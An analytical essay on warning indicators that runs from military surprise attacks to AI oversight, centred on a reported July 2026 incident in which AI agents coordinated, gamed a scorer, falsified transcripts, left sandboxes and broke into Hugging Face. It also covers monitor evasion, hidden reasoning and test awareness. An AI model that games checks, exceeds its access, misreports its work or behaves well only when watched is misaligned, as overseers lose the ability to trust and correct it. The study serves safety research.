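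Israel also had the attack plan, which its officials called "Jericho Wall". According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, intelligence officers obtained an outline in 2018 and a detailed version in May 2022. Most senior officers who discussed it thought it was a guide to the forces Hamas wanted to build, even though Hamas had practised capturing Israeli communities and bases. Shapira (2025) writes in *Early Warning Revisited* that military intelligence considered the plan "imaginary" because it believed Hamas could not carry it out. He adds that Israeli officials believed their earlier operations, especially one in May 2021, had deterred Hamas from starting a war.

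The plan described an attack unlike any that Hamas had made, but officers judged it by what Hamas had done before. Southern Command's worst case for a surprise attack had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points, while Hamas had more than 60 attack routes, according to DW. The general staff considered rockets the main threat from Gaza, and earlier rounds of fighting had led it to devote most of its intelligence effort to them. The night before the attack, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, concentrated on a possible attack through tunnels. His first question after the attack began was about a tunnel, but Hamas did not use any to cross the border. He later said that nobody had told him about Jericho Wall.

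Two or three junior members of military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan, and some of these warnings came up again in the weeks before the attack. The army also set up "red teams" to challenge accepted views, but at the end of September 2023 they largely agreed with the accepted view that Hamas did not want to escalate.

Investigators later learned that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023. Israeli intelligence did not notice either time. If it had issued a warning in April 2023, officials would probably have remembered it as a false alarm, even though the danger was real.

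Major General Roni Numa, who leads a separate inquiry into the handling of the plan, said in July 2026 that Israel had failed to understand Hamas's plans for nearly a decade. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), he was also shocked that some units thought speech-to-text software could replace people who knew Arabic and could interpret what they heard.

### How an opponent can defeat an indicator

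An opponent who knows or guesses the indicators can avoid showing them. Before Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Japanese fleet sailed towards Hawaii in radio silence while stations on land sent false messages. Copple writes that the American naval intelligence officer Edward Layton saw no significance in the missing signals and assumed that the aircraft carriers were still in home waters. Similarly, an AI model that recognises a test might behave well only during that test.

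An opponent can also show the signs repeatedly without attacking, until the other side stops responding. Egypt did this with its exercises. Before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American intelligence had received reports about once a month for at least a year that an attack would come on a particular date. The report for June got no more attention than the others. Grabo suspected that North Korean or Soviet agents had planted most or all of these reports, though she could not prove it.

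The table uses Bayes' rule to show the effect of both methods. It starts from the earlier example's 10% prior chance of danger and 95% sensitivity, and adds false alarms in 5% of safe situations. In the second row, the opponent hides so well that the indicator catches only 30% of dangers. In the third, exercises raise the false alarm rate to 50%.

| What the opponent does | Chance of danger after a signal | Chance of danger after silence |
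|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 0.6% |
| Avoids the sign | 40% | 7.6% |
| Shows the sign repeatedly | 17% | 1.1% |

Hiding preparations mainly makes the absence of warning signs useless as evidence that no attack is coming, while repeating them without attacking mainly makes the signs themselves useless as a warning. Testing the indicator on past attacks would not reveal either problem, because the opponent changes its behaviour afterwards. Even if the defender never publishes a list of indicators, an opponent can learn what the defender watches by seeing what makes it react.

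Fear that an opponent will notice a response can weaken it. On the night of 6 October 2023, Israeli commanders ordered higher readiness but no tank movements or aircraft launches that Hamas might notice. They wanted to avoid provoking Hamas and to protect the intelligence methods that had picked up the signs. They did not raise the alert level of the 671 soldiers stationed with the Gaza Division, 157 of whom died the next day.

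Warnings can also lose credibility when nobody is trying to deceive. In 1939 and 1940, Colonel Hans Oster, deputy head of German counterintelligence, secretly told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date Hitler set for attacking Western Europe. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times. Oster gave a week's notice of the final date, 10 May 1940, but the Dutch did not alert their forces. His earlier reports had accurately described plans that Hitler then changed, but the Dutch trusted him less because of them.

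Analysts may withdraw a correct warning because their readers are tired of it. In October 1969, the American warning committee's weekly report began forecasting a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. After eight weeks, the committee dropped the forecast because readers had started to question it, though the committee still believed it. It renewed the warning in January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

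### RYAN and the fear of a Western attack

Soviet intelligence made the opposite mistake. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence agency, and its military counterpart began a systematic search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear strike. They called the programme RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Soviet leaders remembered June 1941, when Germany invaded after Stalin had dismissed repeated warnings, and they did not want to be caught the same way again.

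The search extended beyond missiles and troops. In 1983 Moscow told KGB officers in London to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, and to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid. By late 1984 the KGB's list had grown to 292 indicators.

With a list that long, something on it will nearly always look alarming. If each of 292 signs independently had a 1% chance of appearing in a given week for an innocent reason, at least one would appear in about 95% of weeks, and the average would be about three a week. A long list is useful only if somebody knows how often its signs appear in normal times.

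The way officers reported made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as support for its fears. In Israel, officers had instead explained away signs that did not fit what their superiors believed, but in both cases an existing belief determined how the signs were interpreted.

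It is less clear how dangerous the fear became. In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise to practise its procedures for using nuclear weapons, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. A 1990 review for the US president concluded that Soviet leaders had been genuinely worried, but the historian Simon Miles argues that they never came close to expecting war during the exercise. Either way, RYAN was a poor remedy for the failure of 1941, because Stalin had plenty of signs of the German attack and collecting more could not correct a leader's judgement.

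### Did the indicators fail, or the people who read them?

Grabo recalls a meeting at which someone pointed out that analysts using indicators had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and China's intervention later that year. A newcomer replied that the analysts could not have done a very good job, because nobody had believed them. This points to a serious objection to using these cases as evidence against precedent-based indicators, since in many of the cases the signs were there but people did not believe them or did not act.

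A committee of experts under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the Israeli army's investigations of 7 October and concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence. According to Israel National News, the committee thought professional analysis of the information could have led to an alert and a significant response. It also blamed the army's culture and the decisions made that night. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) likewise traces the failure to how people handled intelligence and disagreement.

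Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes judging the analysis, the communication of the warning and decision-makers' response separately, since a warning can succeed at one stage and fail at another. The Dutch in 1940 had an excellent source and ignored him, so a longer list of indicators would not have helped them.

The objection is less convincing for 1973 and 2023, because past events shaped both what Israeli officials watched and what they were prepared to believe. In 1973 they monitored airfields because they expected a war to begin with air strikes, and they dismissed the troops at the canal because troops had been there before. In 2023 the army's signals intelligence unit had a policy of tracking senior Hamas leaders but not junior commanders, so it missed much of the activity as Hamas briefed dozens of its members on Friday afternoon and thousands overnight. Disbelief made this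 gap in the indicators worse.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 shows that the traditional indicators can still work. American and British intelligence warned of an attack three months ahead. The signs Copple lists are Russia's public statements about Ukrainian territory, mass movements of troops towards the border and, on 19 February, field hospitals nearby. An army needs most of these for a large invasion, so Russia could not easily do without them. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 without invading, but American officials did not conclude that the second build-up was equally harmless. France and Germany were caught off guard because their leaders refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

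Grabo advised analysts to judge whether an opponent is preparing to attack, which they have a good chance of getting right, and to trust any forecast of the date much less. Governments that follow this advice have to stay alert for as long as the opposing forces remain ready. That would have meant staying alert for about three more weeks in Czechoslovakia and about four months in Laos.

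## AI warning shots and the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Armies hide their preparations because they expect someone to be watching. AI researchers disagree about whether a dangerous AI system would hide its preparations too, and so about whether people will get a warning shot before a catastrophe. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face's servers without being told to. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The incident lets us check the researchers' arguments against a real event.

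### Why smaller failures might come first

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah are among those who expect smaller failures before any catastrophe. On this view, some AI systems with bad aims will try to achieve them while still too weak to succeed. If abilities grow gradually, there should also be a period when AI systems can do noticeable damage but people can still stop them.

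Developers also run huge numbers of copies, which gives rare behaviour many chances to show itself. Suppose that one run in 10,000 includes a visible attempt to do something harmful. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one attempt in *N* runs is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*N*

This is about 63% for 10,000 runs and more than 99% for 50,000.

The assumption of independence is weak. If a model has learned to behave well whenever it predicts that misbehavior would be caught, all its copies will behave well in the same situations, so running more of them will reveal little.

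### Why a capable system might wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A weak AI system whose aims conflict with those of its makers has a reason to cooperate, because they could otherwise change it or shut it down. It loses that reason once it is strong enough to stop them. Testers therefore cannot tell from good behaviour whether a system shares its makers' aims or is waiting until it is strong enough. Bostrom also imagined a period in which accidents became rarer as AI systems became smarter. People would reasonably conclude that smarter systems are safer, and this pattern would hold until a system became smart enough to turn on them.

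A treacherous turn requires a system that can judge whether it will succeed. A system that can attempt something harmful but is bad at predicting whether it will be caught will give itself away. Gradual progress makes such systems more likely but does not guarantee them, since models might learn to recognise tests before they can do much harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of more advanced AI, doubt that a warning shot would help much even if it came. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a system much weaker than the ones they fear most. People may then fix that system's particular fault. Or, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say they had to build better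 AI quickly to defend against pandemics.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI developers could learn the right lesson. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause and correct the design. When an AI model misbehaves, Yudkowsky and Soares write, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

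In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the writer Gwern Branwen objects to the term, calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He argues that people who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot are saying only that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them. His example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Many people found the threats funny because Sydney could not carry them out, and Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch.

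Branwen's criticism also applies to the definition used here, because nobody can tell until later whether an incident has changed what people believe or do. People can avoid the circularity by agreeing on tripwires instead of waiting for a warning shot.

These writers are partly answering different questions:

- Will an incident come before the catastrophe?
- Will it resemble the catastrophe?
- Will people act on it?

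Christiano and Shah's argument is about whether an incident will come before a catastrophe. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that one will, but it applies only to systems capable of waiting, so weaker systems could still cause incidents even if he is right. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly doubt that an incident would resemble the catastrophe or that people would respond well, and Branwen doubts that people would even agree it had been a warning.

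### What the agents did

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account of the attack on it is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

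From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tests. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by using a specified weakness in a program. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure their full abilities. It gave each agent a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended the agents to work alone. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

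An estimated 30–40% of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

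The agents quickly worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the tests and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their attempts to look up solutions, but also says many agents continued because of their beliefs about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

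Both accounts describe a form of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a good score in a way its developers did not intend. The scale and organisation were unusual. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. A few agents refused to take part.

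Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were simple tests of a way to mislead the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied almost nothing from before 7 July or after 13 July. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The count of agents is probably more reliable than the explanation of their motives, because the count depends more on simple searches of the records.

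### Two months of signs

OpenAI's technical report describes two months of related activity leading up to the attack. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes and found ways to reach the internet without permission. The table shows what happened after people at OpenAI noticed.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet | A team noticed, but the leaders of the response in July did not know about the message board |
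| 27 June | Set off a security alert | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but advised that the tests did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Rebuilt the service, which erased the messages |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | Resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Found login details for Hugging Face and broke in | Did not detect the attack |
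| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | Responded to an alert, stopped the tests and connected the activity with Hugging Face |

An indicator gave a signal two weeks before the attack, so this was not simply a miss. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders identified the message board as part of the problem. As in Israel in October 2023, different people held different parts of the information.

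OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not use it on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, it improved the monitor for its retrospective review using what it learned from the incident. As with Google's revised flu model, success on the incident that shaped the monitor is weak evidence that the monitor would detect a different one.

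### What people had foreseen and what was new

Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter article from early August 2026, argues that little about the break-in was new and lists several earlier incidents that should have served as warnings. In a 2025 operation, Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's Claude model for most of the work. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had left a sandbox and posted on public web pages without instruction.

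The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The table compares such warning signs with the July break-in. The example of OpenAI's o1 model comes from Yudkowsky and Soares.

| What the agents did in July | Earlier sign | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated on a test | OpenAI's o1 model hacked its way to winning a similar challenge | Hundreds of agents worked for days to deceive a scorer |
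| Left their sandboxes | Claude Mythos Preview had done so | The agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses |
| Attacked another organisation | People had used AI models for most of the work in earlier attacks | No person chose the target or started the attack |
| Worked together | OpenAI's agents had exchanged notes since May | About 1,200 agents took part, and some put the group's work before their own tasks |

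The newsletter is right that each element had a precedent, but it appeared about three weeks before METR's investigation. It described a single internal model that had worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, and was written without knowledge of the 1,200 agents. The earlier incidents made it reasonable to expect that an agent would break out of a test and attack something, but gave much less reason to expect that hundreds of agents, each meant to work alone, would organise themselves to do it.

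OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three cases of its models getting out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. An incident can serve as a warning only if somebody finds it, and Anthropic seems to have found these only because another company's incident prompted it to look.

The July break-in supported Christiano and Shah's argument. A system attacked even though it was too weak to get away with it, while the developer was running many copies, and people stopped it before it caused a catastrophe.

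The incident provides much less evidence about the treacherous turn. The agents were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people. Another AI system that was waiting for a chance to defeat its makers would have behaved normally during those weeks, so the events would have looked much the same whether or not such a system existed. The break-in shows that some capable models misbehave openly, but it gives little reason to think that all of them would.

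### How companies and governments responded

Politicians reacted quickly. By 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a bill in the House of Representatives proposed to let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models, as Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). On 3 August, according to Digital Spirits, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI CEO Sam Altman for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes further demands for information in September.

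Altman declined an invitation to testify at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI companies should pay for damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

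California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this makes the company a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

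Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, as Huo reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He also described it as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). His claim that the attack was foreseeable is strongest for the period after 27 June, when OpenAI's staff had seen agents misuse the same service. It is weaker for the size of the attack, which the published incidents did not suggest. OpenAI replied that other companies have the same problem, which may well be true but would also make the problem easier to foresee.

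OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it meant to release. This form of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In late August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. It also began requiring monitors to read the written reasoning of its more capable models during tests and training with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

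The break-in was only one reason for these steps. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first announced a pause after assessing the hacking abilities of its next model, Astra. In the week after the disclosure, Altman had been in Washington to press for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

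Not everyone concluded that AI models needed tighter control. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that some closed models refused to help defend against the attack because of their safety restrictions, while an open model did help. It concludes that strict guardrails can harm defenders and that open models can be useful. This may be a fair point about defence, but the disagreement also supports Branwen's view that people do not automatically agree on what an incident means.

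People did more after this incident than after the earlier ones. Digital Spirits suggests that this was partly because OpenAI itself said the break-in was important, whereas Anthropic had reported the Mythos Preview escape deep inside a 244-page document. If so, public alarm is a poor measure of how serious an incident is. Much of the official response consisted of questions, proposals and lawsuits, which may take years to change how companies work.

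### Cheating that spreads between agents

A company that tests agents one at a time may learn little about how they will behave together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents were told not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

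When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' code. Code that passed the tests carried the label "accepted", even if it had passed by cheating. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The teammate explains only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A later experiment gives a fairer comparison because it kept the instructions the same and changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

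| OpenAI model | No accepted cheat in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

In all three models, most agents cheated when they could see one accepted cheat. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but didn't stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left it in the record, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Honest agents could slow the spread by posting a warning in the team's chat, but this worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. Despite the warning, 82% of agents cheated when the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

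Low cheating rates in tests of single agents can also mislead, because a team has more chances to produce the first cheat. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, at least one will cheat in about 69% of teams. If the system accepts that cheat and shows it to the other agents, the 7% rate no longer applies to them.

The effect varied between models and problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI one. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem but not on the second, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem.

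These experiments show that the same model can follow a rule when alone and break it when among other agents. Vaid recommends that developers test for this by letting agents see one another's graded work. The result for agents working alone with the extra sentence also suggests that tests of single agents would reveal some group problems if the instructions matched those used in practice. The experiments do not explain why the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, where the tasks were different and most of the agents ran on an internal model that Vaid did not test.

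### How July 2026 could become the next misleading pattern

Anyone designing AI warning indicators can now base them on a vivid and unusually well-documented incident. The obvious indicators would be unauthorised messages between agents, long efforts on impossible tasks, and written reasoning about fooling a scorer. These are worth watching for because agents with similar training may do the same things again, but their absence does not show that nothing is wrong.

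People mostly learn about conspicuous incidents, so a record of known incidents will make AI failures look more conspicuous than they are. The agents in July overloaded a service, filled a message board with tens of thousands of messages, and broke into a company that noticed and announced the intrusion. A few agents working quietly inside one company's network might do none of this.

The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, because they were trying to fool an automatic scorer and seemed to think it would not check their reasoning. Agents trying to deceive people might leave less evidence.

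The timing could also mislead people into expecting weeks to respond. Sixty days passed between the first note in May and the first access to Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but after OpenAI erased the first message board, agents took less than three days to get from the main new board to Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI acknowledges that "Future incidents may not resemble this one" and says it wants methods that also work against unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour. Several of its planned changes nevertheless address what went wrong in July, such as training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. These changes are sensible, but if they work, the signs seen in July will become rarer, and their absence will be weaker evidence that agents are not misbehaving in other ways.

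The next reported problem was different. According to Boone, Bonta noted that OpenAI had disclosed in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. An indicator designed to detect another message board would have missed this problem.

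## Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour

The agents that attacked Hugging Face described much of what they were doing in their written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. AI companies use this text, also called a chain of thought, as a warning indicator because earlier models often wrote that they were about to take a shortcut, which let readers catch them. Anyone reassured when a newer model's reasoning mentions no shortcut is assuming that the model would have mentioned one. Several results from 2026 suggest that this assumption is becoming less reliable.

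### Why models write their plans down

A language model does only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each word, so it does better on hard problems if it writes out intermediate steps and builds on them, as people do with long division. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) points out that a model may reveal its reasoning because it has to write out the steps to solve the problem, or because it tends to write them out even when it doesn't have to.

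A model's tendency to disclose information in its written reasoning can disappear more easily than its need to reason in writing to complete a task. In the same work, researchers trained models to change the style of their reasoning on maths problems. The models then disclosed less of their own accord, although nobody had trained them to conceal anything. Side tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor.

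The case for reading the reasoning rests largely on experiments from 2025. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read the reasoning of a stronger one as it worked on coding tasks, and found that this could be far more effective at catching cheating than checking only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) cites mixed results on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. So the indicator's best results were for one kind of misbehaviour, cheating on coding tasks.

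Baker and colleagues also tried penalising a model for writing about cheating. After enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that developers could cause the same problem indirectly. For example, training a model's final answers to look good may also change its reasoning, because the same parts of the model produce both.

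Korbak and colleagues added that even using the indicator to find and fix faults in training tasks could weaken it. When a model writes that it is exploiting a fault, developers can fix that fault. They will find fewer of the faults that models exploit without saying so, and training will keep rewarding models for exploiting them. After several rounds of fixes, a larger share of the remaining exploits may be ones that models don't mention.

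### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, like the cheating behind the Hugging Face break-in. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

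| What Google measured | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| How often words about hacking appeared in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% measures the model's wording. The solutions showed more signs of cheating than before, but someone who watched only the 61% figure would have concluded that the penalty had removed most of the cheating. Counting words failed much as Google Flu Trends had, because the link between the words and what they indicated had changed.

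The silent share in the last row is a proportion of the hacks, not of all solutions. It shows that the indicator became less sensitive, since a perfect reader of the reasoning could have caught 88.8% of the hacks at the start but only 63.6% by the end.

To combine the figures roughly, suppose 1,000 of every 10,000 solutions were hacks at the start, and the number of hacks grew by 26%, in line with the features in the solutions.

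| | Start of the run | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks in 10,000 solutions | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Silent hacks | 112 | 459 |
| Chance that a solution with no mention is a hack | 1.2% | 5.0% |

On these assumptions, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks with some mention fell by about 10%, much less than the 61% fall in wording. The model may have written less about each hack, or stopped discussing hacks that it considered but did not carry out. A reader who looked for any mention would have been misled less than one who counted words.

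In a similar run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though it comes from a small run that was not part of any production model. Google's figures would also miss any hack that left no trace in either the reasoning or the solution, so the true silent share could have been higher. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

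### Harder problems with no visible steps

Developers can avoid that mistake, but written reasoning can also become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, published evidence of this in December 2026. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the results in detail.

AISI tested how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for models tested earlier. The test did not measure how much a model could plan a harmful action unseen, which is a different kind of task. But someone reading a model's reasoning can no longer assume that the model must write out anything that would take a person half an hour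 to work out.

AISI also explicitly instructed models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, looked for the causes of both changes. The study tracked what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. It found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as their pretraining improves. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and researchers score the result by its perplexity:

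perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ* )

Here *N* is the number of words in a test passage, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the actual *i*th word. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity was associated with greater ability to reason without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture increased that ability.

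In later stages of training, models gained control over what they write, through reinforcement learning and through training on other models' text. A model trained on the reasoning of one with more control can gain more control itself.

Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, because a model that could hide its reasoning may still write it out. They nevertheless expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and wants every leading company to publish its own figures. The link is a problem for developers because lower perplexity is one of their main goals.

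OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, introduced a test of how well models can control their written reasoning and found that leading models scored low. The finding was correct for the models tested, but it was already incomplete. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on the test than any model current in October 2026, but nobody knew this when the model came out because the test did not yet exist.

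AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, its May 2026 report on how oversight could weaken. AISI's researchers then tracked the properties they thought mattered most. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

### Models that recognise a test

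In written reasoning, testers also often see evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that a model may state this recognition or show it only in its internal activity, which researchers can partly read with special tools.

In one of AISI's tests before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told they were being monitored.

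Anthropic reports a lower figure for Mythos 5.2 because its measure is narrower. It used tools that read the model's internal activity, and counted a transcript only if awareness of a test seemed to have shaped a real choice. It counted 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders cannot correct the audit's results.

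One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. (Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards.)

| Model | Took the shortcut, no line | Took the shortcut, with the line |
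|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A tester who announced the test would have seen only a fifth as much cheating from Fable 5.2. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post saying that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious they are being tested.

The model's own account was also misleading. peralice at first suspected faults in the software that had marked some solutions as cheating, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of them seemed honest. But the numbers in those descriptions turned out to differ from the numbers in the code in small ways that mattered.

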